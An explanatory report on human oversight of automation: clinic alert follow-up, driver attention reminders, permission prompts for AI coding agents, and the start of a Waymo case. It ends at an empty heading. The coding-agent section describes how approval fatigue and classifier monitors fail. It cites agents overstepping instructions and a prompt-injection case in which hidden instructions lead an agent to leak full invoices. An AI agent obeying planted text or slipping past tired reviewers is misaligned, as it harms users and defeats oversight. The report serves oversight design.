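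Most of the running cost is staff time. If reading a record takes ten minutes and each attempted call takes five (both figures are invented), half of the 1,256 flagged records would take about 105 hours to read, and three calls for each of 328 patients would take at most another 82. That comes to about 12 hours a month for 36 clinicians combined, or 2.4 hours for each additional patient evaluated. This seems a reasonable amount of time to spend on a possible cancer, though it would be absurd for an overdue cholesterol test.

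The reading is worthwhile because without it, 40% of the messages would have been false alarms, most of them apparently about patients whose follow-up the search had missed. Clinicians might soon have treated the calls the way they treated the emails.

Once written, the searches take little work to extend. *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results* (2024) applied this group's method to 14 years of national VA data and six kinds of test. The study looked back at old cases, so nobody had to telephone a clinician about each one.

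### When a task counts as complete

Software can easily log that someone has opened a message. Tracking the task to completion requires a definition of completion, and a weak one can still let missed follow-up go unnoticed. In the Houston study, ordering another test counted as follow-up, although a patient may never hear about the appointment or may miss it. The colorectal search used a stricter definition, which required that a colonoscopy had taken place.

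The definition of follow-up also has to allow for a decision to wait. A doctor may reasonably watch a slightly raised prostate reading for a few months, and the trial accepted this as follow-up if the doctor had written it down. Without that option, the doctor would keep getting reminders about a patient who was receiving proper care.

Singh and colleagues propose that unopened alerts stay on the screen, perhaps indefinitely, until the clinician signs them and states what action was taken. They also want the software to withdraw alerts that no longer matter and to check for the specific response that each result requires. The automatic check is essential because a busy clinician can sign a statement as mechanically as open a message, like the one who signed off a note without correcting the order.

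### What carries over to autonomous systems

The gap between opening an alert and acting on it should also appear with autonomous systems, because it comes from the people who receive alerts and hardly depends on what sends them. An operations team that tracks how quickly its engineers acknowledge alerts about an AI agent is collecting the same kind of data as the Houston log. It would learn more by checking whether someone has revoked the agent's access or restored the file it deleted. Shared alerts likewise need one named person with a deadline, and a backup who is notified when the deadline passes.

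The trial's timing would be too slow for an autonomous system that keeps acting while it waits for a response. The trial's searches allowed 30 to 90 days before they treated a patient as overdue. A scan result stays the same during that time, although the disease may progress. Knight Capital's router lost $460 million in 45 minutes. A system like that might need a search for overdue responses every few seconds, and emails and calls would be too slow. However, designers can make many autonomous systems stop until the owner responds.

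Completion can also be harder to verify with AI agents. A colonoscopy leaves a report by another doctor, so the search did not have to rely on the clinician who was supposed to arrange it. If an AI agent can close its own tickets, a closed ticket is weak evidence of completion. When the overseer's task is to judge whether an agent's plan is safe, the only record may be a click on "approve", which is the same kind of evidence as an opened alert.

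## Attention reminders for drivers of partly automated cars

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed, but for most of the last six seconds before the crash she was looking down toward her phone.

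Many ordinary cars are now partly automated. They steer, accelerate and brake by themselves for long stretches, while the driver has to keep watching and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example. Because attention declines during long periods of monitoring, these cars give attention reminders, which are alerts about the driver's attention rather than the road.

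### What the Uber car detected

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Over the next four seconds, the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

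The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then, avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. In such an emergency, the software was designed to wait one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It didn't alert the operator when the wait began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

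An alert finally sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 12 feet from the woman. The operator had looked up by then and was just starting to steer. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber's design relied on the operator as the main protection in an emergency but didn't alert her when the emergency began. Removing the delay would have given her only one more second, though. Nineteen minutes earlier, the car had warned her that the software was about to switch off, and she took control three seconds later. People can react faster than that in an emergency, but probably not fast enough to look up, understand the situation and stop a car within 1.2 seconds.

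Uber's modified Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered their systems incompatible, partly because the radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact. Even if the driver had done nothing, the automatic brakes would have prevented the collision in 17 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

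After the crash, Uber ran Volvo's safety systems alongside its own and removed the one-second delay. It reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

### What the operator was doing

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. The operator's phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, and in the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

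The agency named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for failing to guard against drivers' complacency about a system that usually works. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Until the previous autumn, a second employee in each car had recorded unusual events, but Uber then gave that job to the driver as well.

A camera inside the car filmed the operator, so Uber had a way to discover her habit. Managers watched such recordings only occasionally, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

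### How a car judges attention

A car can't measure attention directly, so it uses signs such as a hand on the wheel or the direction of the driver's eyes. These signs can mislead in the same way as the record of an opened alert in the veterans' clinics.

Some steering wheels contain a torque sensor, which measures turning force. It doesn't detect a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it, and a knee can register as a hand. Other steering wheels detect touch, so they register a hand even when it is still. Neither type detects whether the driver is watching the road.

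A camera can follow the driver's eyes or, if it can't see them, the position of the head. Such a camera could have detected that the operator in Tempe was looking down. But darkness and sunglasses can hide the eyes. For *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues filmed Tesla drivers for a month and could not tell where they were looking in about a third of the clips, often for these reasons. They used ordinary video, so a dedicated eye-tracking camera should do better.

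Even perfect eye tracking would not detect that a driver looking at the road is thinking about something else. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets international rules for approving partly automated cars, acknowledges that current monitoring systems can't directly assess a driver's mental engagement.

### From a reminder to a stopped car

UN Regulation 171 took effect in September 2024. It requires cars to monitor both hands and eyes, and to escalate if the driver doesn't respond. Suppose a driver on a highway looks down at a phone at 65 mph and keeps reading. The original text sets these latest times for each step:

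| Seconds after looking away | What the car must do by then | Distance traveled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ask the driver to look at the road, with a visual message and usually a sound or vibration | about 480 feet |
| 8 | Repeat the request more strongly, always with a sound or vibration | about 760 feet |
| 13 | Tell the driver to take over the steering immediately | about 1,240 feet |
| 18 | Begin bringing the car to a safe stop | about 1,720 feet |

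Manufacturers may escalate sooner or skip steps. The sequence of warnings for taking hands off the wheel is slower. The car must show a visual message within five seconds of the driver letting go, or within ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. It must add a sound or vibration within another ten seconds and, if the driver still doesn't respond, begin stopping within ten more.

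Reminders that start gently are less annoying and less likely to startle a driver into swerving. However, a silent message is of little use to a driver who isn't looking at the screen, so the rules for reminders to look at the road usually require a second signal from the start.

The safe stop is a timeout action, which a system takes when no reply comes in time. Waiting for the driver to respond is dangerous in a moving car, but so is stopping on a highway, so a car that can propose or start lane changes must be able to move toward a slower or emergency lane when that is safe. If a driver's inattention triggers more than one safe stop in a drive, the car must lock the driver out of the system until the next start.

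The regulation doesn't cover test cars like Uber's, but its timings show what such reminders could have done in Tempe. The operator began her last look down six seconds before the impact, so the first reminder might not have come until one second before it, when she looked up anyway. The 26.5-second look, about 23 minutes earlier on the same stretch of road, was a much better opportunity to intervene because it would have set off every step in the table, including the stop. Reminders are therefore more useful for interrupting a habit of looking away early on than for getting a distracted driver to react just before a crash.

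Short looks at the road are harder to deal with because a driver can count as attentive again after as little as 0.2 seconds. Someone who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2 would watch the road only 4% of the time without reaching the five-second limit. The regulation requires manufacturers to address repeated short looks, for example by requiring a longer look back at the road, but lets them choose the method.

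### A month with Autopilot or Pilot Assist

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study how drivers respond to reminders over time. Mueller and colleagues lent 14 people a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month each. None of them had used partial automation before. Together they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles.

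At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only through the torque sensor. A reminder began silently, with an icon, a written message and a flashing blue light on the central screen. If the driver did not nudge the wheel or use certain controls, the car usually added a tone after about 15 seconds, then more insistent ones. Finally, it slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

Drivers stopped 98% of the reminders during the silent stage. Another 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts. After a lockout, three drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on, two of them within two seconds on at least one occasion, which suggests that they had either missed the message or not understood it.

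The drivers' behavior changed considerably over the month:

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Share of reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The Volvo study covered 29 drivers, who each had a 2017 S90 with Pilot Assist for four weeks. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the drivers ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Volvo updated the software during the study, so the researchers compared three groups. Drivers in the two earlier groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. Drivers in the last group, who had updated reminders, did not become more distracted, but they were distracted more than 30% of the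 time throughout.

The updated reminders may have prevented an increase in the last group, but the researchers had also recruited only people who drove a lot on highways for that group, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes. The results appeared in a journal as *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025).

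### Did drivers learn to pay attention?

Escalated reminders and lockouts could have fallen because the Tesla drivers learned from Autopilot to pay attention, or because they learned the least they had to do to silence the reminders. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, favors the second explanation. He says that if a car trains people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that.

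Escalations would fall whether drivers had become more attentive or had learned the timing. More attentive drivers should also have set off fewer silent reminders, but the rate of silent reminders rose by 26%. This increase fits the timing explanation better, because drivers who knew the timing could set off more silent reminders without letting them escalate.

That increase probably understates the change, because many of the early reminders were false alarms. In the first week, drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of four in five reminders but were not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. By the fourth week, most reminders went to drivers who had let go. Based on the figures in the table, silent reminders to drivers with no hands on the wheel rose from about 50 to about 190 per 1,000 miles. This estimate is rough because the videos did not always show the driver's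 hands.

Drivers' behavior around the silent reminders also supports the less flattering explanation. Between the first and last weeks, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Time spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by nine points, as did time spent on activities unrelated to driving. Drivers still took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel, but they removed their hands about a second sooner after the reminder stopped.

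The reminders didn't make drivers watch the road more, even briefly. Drivers looked at the road for 77% of the ten seconds before a silent reminder, 56% of the time it was on and 74% of the ten seconds afterwards. They looked away during the reminder mostly because it appeared on the central screen.

The study doesn't prove that the reminders caused the growing inattention, because it had no group of drivers without reminders. People may instead have become more confident in Autopilot. In an earlier Volvo study, described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. Mueller and colleagues analyzed only the periods around reminders, so they can't say how attentive the drivers were during the rest of each trip.

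The reminders may still have made driving safer. The longer drivers look away, the more likely they are to crash, so many short lapses may be less dangerous than a few long ones. Lockouts also became rarer, and the driver with the most lockouts learned to respond sooner. IIHS accepts that this could be an improvement but points out that attention between lapses has little value if the lapses become frequent enough.

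If the sequence starts again after every nudge, the hundredth reminder is the same as the first. Mueller and colleagues suggest that cars could instead adjust reminders to how often a driver has recently needed them, how far they escalated and what the driver did afterwards. A driver who let go of the wheel after each reminder would then get an earlier or stronger warning next time. The researchers have not tested this, but it would address the behavior they observed more directly than a louder tone would. It would also work better with a more accurate sensor, because otherwise drivers whose hands were on the wheel all along could get the earlier or stronger warnings too.

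### Tesla's recall and the doubts about its remedy

In December 2023, Tesla recalled every car it had sold in the United States with any version of Autopilot. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, had spent about two years investigating crashes that involved the system. NHTSA's *RQ24009 Open Resume* quotes Tesla's statement that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla carried out the recall through a software update, so owners did not have to visit a garage.

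NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened a review of whether the update worked. According to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*, one of the regulator's concerns was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. A safeguard is much weaker if the people most likely to misuse the system can turn it off.

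NHTSA also had evidence from crashes and its own tests. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that at least 20 updated cars had crashed. That count alone can't show whether the update reduced crashes, because about two million cars were eligible for it and the count comes without their mileage or a comparison group. The tests are more informative about reminders. When NHTSA covered the driver-facing camera, it found no difference in when the warnings began between cars with and without the update.

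This result suggests that covering the camera removes any improvement in the timing of the updated reminders, but it doesn't show how well they work when the camera can see the driver. UN Regulation 171 is only somewhat stricter about a camera that can't see the driver. If a car temporarily can't tell whether the driver is looking at the road, the system may keep running but must not take the car out of its lane.

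By January 28, 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or about 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It remains unclear whether the update has made drivers more attentive or whether NHTSA has reached a conclusion about it. The month-long Tesla study can't show the update's effect because Autopilot did not yet use its camera to monitor drivers when the study took place.

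Cameras may soon have to do more of the driver monitoring. In April 2026, a UN working group received a proposal to let cars withhold requests to hold the wheel at up to 130 km/h (81 mph) on highway-like roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Drivers would no longer have to nudge the wheel just to trigger a sensor, but they might learn to avoid camera-based reminders with quick glances at the road. Another proposal from the same month, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), includes stronger monitoring and warnings for disengaged drivers. Regulators could test such a system by following drivers for several months and measuring how long they watch the road between reminders and how quickly they respond to each one.

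## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Users approve almost everything an AI coding agent asks for, and many admit that they often don't look closely. Yet an agent should be easier to oversee than a partly automated car, because it can stop and wait for as long as its user needs, while the car keeps moving as it waits for its driver to respond.

A coding agent is an AI program that writes software by acting on a programmer's computer. If a programmer asks it to fix a login page, it reads the project's files, changes them, runs tests and tries again when the tests fail. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, although the second survey was smaller.

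### What the user sees

Agents do much of their work through shell commands, which are typed instructions that make a computer do things like delete a folder or install a program. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* manual, Claude Code in "manual mode" stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, and shows a short approval request called a permission prompt. The user can allow the action, refuse it, or allow it and turn off similar prompts from then on.

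Most permission prompts show a command without explaining what it will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the typical prompt in commercial agents is a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py". This command looks routine but runs whatever code setup.py contains, so users who approve it without opening the file don't know what they have approved.

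A command can look more or less dangerous than it is. Deleting a folder called node_modules looks alarming, but the folder usually holds only components that the programmer can download again. The command "git reset --hard" looks harmless but can erase a day's uncommitted changes.

### Almost every command approved

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Sometimes Claude Code instead presents a plan, a written description of what it proposes to do, and users reject 39% of those.

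The 97% figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully users review commands, since careful and exhausted reviewers can both approve nearly everything. The contrast with plans is more suggestive, but plans also differ from commands in content. A plan is written in ordinary language and covers the whole task, so a user can reject it because it is too complicated or solves the wrong problem. Few users have a similar opinion about a routine command, such as one that lists the files in a folder. The menu also invites users to reject plans, because the option for refusing one is to keep planning and tell Claude what to change. The 39% figure therefore shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

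Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes this choice to the number of prompts, which can reach hundreds in one session. Of the 290 reports the paper analyzes, 80 involved users who had made approval automatic and 31 involved uninformative prompts.

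In a survey of 203 users of coding agents by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that chance could explain. Reviewing actions can catch problems that reviewing code misses, since a command that copies a password to another computer may leave no trace in the finished code.

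Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users probably both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reported and come from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general. Still, if warnings about risk were enough to make people read prompts, the developers who had heard of a problem should have had the lower percentage.

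In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals could learn the wrong thing. They also want prompts to distinguish between refusing one action and refusing an entire approach, because otherwise the agent may try to reach the same result another way.

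### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested how well people review commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what was presented as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each action.

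The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
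| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed every command alongside the classifier, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the 937 the classifier stopped alone. The testers refused 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands probably resembled harmless ones closely enough that both the testers and the classifier missed them, just as two alert channels can fail together when they share a cause of failure.

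Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and which is closely related to alarm fatigue. But fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failure, because five in six testers approved the dangerous command even near the start. They may already have had a habit of approving prompts without paying close attention, or they may not have recognized the danger.

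Alternatively, the participants may not have cared, because they worked in a test environment where they would have lost nothing if a folder was deleted. Developers are presumably more careful with their own projects. The task may also have suited the classifier, which checks whether an action fits the user's request. A dangerous command unrelated to the request is easier to catch than one that goes slightly too far in carrying it out.

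Anthropic also sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why automatic review would become the default. It has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption, which is a good reason to want an independent replication, but the gap is very large. Developers working on their own projects would have to refuse more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

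Anthropic's comparison from real use is much weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, and had an AI model grade how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious unrequested harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automatic review.

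All of these sessions had been flagged, so the percentages depend partly on how many harmless sessions the software flagged. Suppose each mode had 10 harmful sessions in 10,000, and the software flagged them all, along with 149 harmless manual sessions and 407 harmless automatic ones. The harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for automatic review, although the two modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes personally, so manual sessions may have involved more live databases.

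### When asking more often is less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that showing a reviewer more of an agent's actions stops helping them block bad ones once the permission prompts use up their attention. An agent that asks five times a day may get five careful answers, but if it asks 500 times, the one dangerous request could arrive when the reviewer has approved 300 harmless ones in a row. Prompts about harmless actions therefore take up the reviewer's time and also leave less attention for the dangerous one.

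Turan models this with 125 agent actions, 83 of which he had labeled as needing approval or a block. An AI model scores each action for risk, and the system asks a reviewer about every action above a threshold. The simulated reviewer answers perfectly up to a capacity of C prompts. After that, the chance of a correct answer to prompt number n falls by two percentage points per prompt, to a minimum of 20%:

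r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

For example, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 is down to 20% by the 65th prompt. Turan then looked for the threshold that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | 64% | 56% | 69% |
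| 25 prompts | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 prompts | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation had no human reviewers. Turan chose the fatigue curve, and he says the result follows from it. The 64% and 72% shares shouldn't guide settings either, because two-thirds of his test actions were risky, and very few real workloads are like that.

He also had an AI model label the actions while playing the role of three imaginary reviewers. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. If real reviewers disagree as much, someone has to decide whose judgment of risk to use before an agent can ask only about "the risky actions".

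Results from Anthropic's testers allow a rough comparison of two prompting systems. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions, 10 of them dangerous. The first system asks about the 40 most suspicious actions, which include eight of the dangerous ones. If the user refuses 17% of those eight, the system stops 1.4 dangerous actions on average. The second system asks about all 400. If the user refuses 17% of the dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, it stops about 0.65, roughly half as many as the first system, despite asking ten times as often.

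This assumes that the extra prompts caused the fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor decided when to show the dangerous command, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study that followed 400 people who reviewed code written by agents, offers some support. As they gained experience, 52% of them approved more and 28% approved less. But the code may have improved in the meantime, and reviewing finished code is a different task from answering a prompt.

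The same calculation also suggests that reducing the number of prompts is not enough. Even the system that asked only 40 times let through more than eight of the ten dangerous actions. Asking less often preserves people's attention, but they still have to understand what they are being asked to approve.

### Automatic review with rare questions

Anthropic's "auto mode" for Claude Code lets software make most permission decisions. Claude Code runs harmless actions, such as reading files, and most edits inside the project without a check. A classifier reviews most other actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes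 back to asking the user.

This arrangement shifts most false alarms from the user to the agent, which tries again without the user seeing a prompt. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed about 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, only about 17% of blocks would be correct at those rates. A person who received such alerts would probably start to ignore them.

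The main objection to the classifier is that it misses some dangerous actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Asking the user would be most valuable in these cases, because the user knows what they meant.

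Users can state limits in advance. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks the agent from sending its changes to the shared copy of the project. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time it checks an action, so the limit can disappear if the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic's manual recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen. At Knight Capital, a fixed limit would likewise have worked without anyone having to remember or notice anything.

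Automatic review is a clear gain for someone who has switched the checks off, but Anthropic acknowledges that it is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully checks every action, and it recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from August 14, 2026, and on its other plans in later versions. Careful reviewers who never chose a mode therefore now get auto mode too, and have to switch back to manual mode to keep the protection they had.

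### Approving the plan instead

When an agent presents a plan for approval, the user answers one substantial question at the start instead of dozens of small ones. They answer it before the agent has changed anything and while they still remember what they wanted. Developers' reasons for stepping in suggest that the plan is the right thing to ask about. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they had stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

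The weakness of plan approval is that a plan describes only what the agent intends to do. "Update the database" could mean adding a column or deleting a table, and the agent may change its approach if the first attempt fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. In Claude Code, the first option for approving a plan usually also switches the session to auto mode, so the user may see no further prompts unless the classifier repeatedly blocks something.

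Deciding in advance what an agent may do worked poorly in at least one experiment. Salerno and colleagues summarize a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved each action, some had an AI model review the actions, and some wrote their own rules about which consequences to allow. The rules stopped the least overreach. People find it hard to foresee what an agent might do, whether they are writing rules or reviewing a plan.

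An approved plan can still be useful if the system later checks the agent's actions against it. The agent would then ask again only when it was about to depart from the plan. Over half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted agents to check in when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted them to ask before changing critical or security-sensitive code. Asking in these cases would mean a handful of questions in most sessions.

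### Prompts that show the consequence

Other researchers keep the prompt but change what it shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case in which no single command looks wrong. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a user who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

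The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 such decisions each, half of them unsafe, in office tasks such as email and purchasing. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. The redesigned prompt repeated the user's original instruction and stated the combined effect, for example that the attachment contained rows from the full invoices. It included the same facts as the chronological log.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
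|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's instruction and chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Redesigned prompt | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing that information added about eight percentage points, but this gain is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 20 points better to four points worse. The redesign didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 of those unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the new prompt.

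Volunteers also knew after a few trials that unsafe requests were common. In real work they are rare, so a demanding prompt mostly delays or blocks legitimate requests. If one request in a thousand were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, the redesigned prompt would stop 0.3 more unsafe requests than the short description for every thousand requests. It would also lead to nearly 60 more refusals of legitimate requests and take over four and a half hours longer. That is worthwhile for bank transfers but clearly not for listing files, so better prompts work best in a system that rarely asks for permission.

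Mitchell and colleagues go further and want designers to treat the reviewer's attention as scarce. They suggest batching related actions, giving reviewers breaks, and asking them at important moments what assumption their approval depends on. They also propose planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as Anthropic did with its testers. A team could treat a missed error as a sign that a reviewer needs rest, but it could also punish the reviewer for it, and the researchers acknowledge that testing reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance. Their position paper draws mostly on research into other kinds of automation, so some of these measures may not work for coding agents.

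### Responsibility without control

Some critics think permission prompts encourage the wrong idea of oversight. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on observations of scientists testing agents in a biology laboratory, argues that builders rely on users to keep agents safe without giving them the means to do so. Users can intervene usefully only if they know what the system tends to get wrong, can see what it is doing, and can change its course. A permission prompt gives them a chance to intervene but little of that knowledge, visibility or control, and their approval is on record if something goes wrong.

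Passi and Singh call such users "moral crumple zones", a term from Madeleine Clare Elish. These users take the blame for failures that other people's decisions made likely, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

Showing users everything wouldn't solve this. In one example Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages (7,230 words) to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Passi and Singh want builders to show the few signs that would reveal a failure in time. They also want organizations that use agents to give overseers training, time and the authority to stop the work.

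Automatic review takes much of this burden off the user, as Anthropic could point out, but the user then sees even less of what the agent does and may still have to answer for it. The critics' proposals are also limited because they depend heavily on an employer, and a freelance programmer working alone has nobody to provide the training or share the responsibility.

European law puts some of this responsibility on the companies that build and use AI systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong advice from a machine.

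These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the start dates for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as software that selects job applicants, and the later one to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A coding agent generally falls into neither group, though one that controls part of a power grid might.

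In a high-risk system, a prompt that displays a raw command would let the overseer refuse the request but would do little to help them understand it or resist the habit of approving it. A company that relies on such prompts could test them by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request and counting how many overseers refuse it.

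## Waymo, 2025: requests for human confirmation during a power cut

Unlike a coding agent, a driverless taxi that waits for permission can delay people other than its user, because it may be standing in the middle of a junction. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had hundreds of driverless taxis in the area. Some of them stopped at dark lights and asked a person to confirm that they could cross. The staff couldn't keep up with the requests, and cars waited in the road. That day, Waymo cars got in the way of fire crews, and one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

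### What the remote staff do

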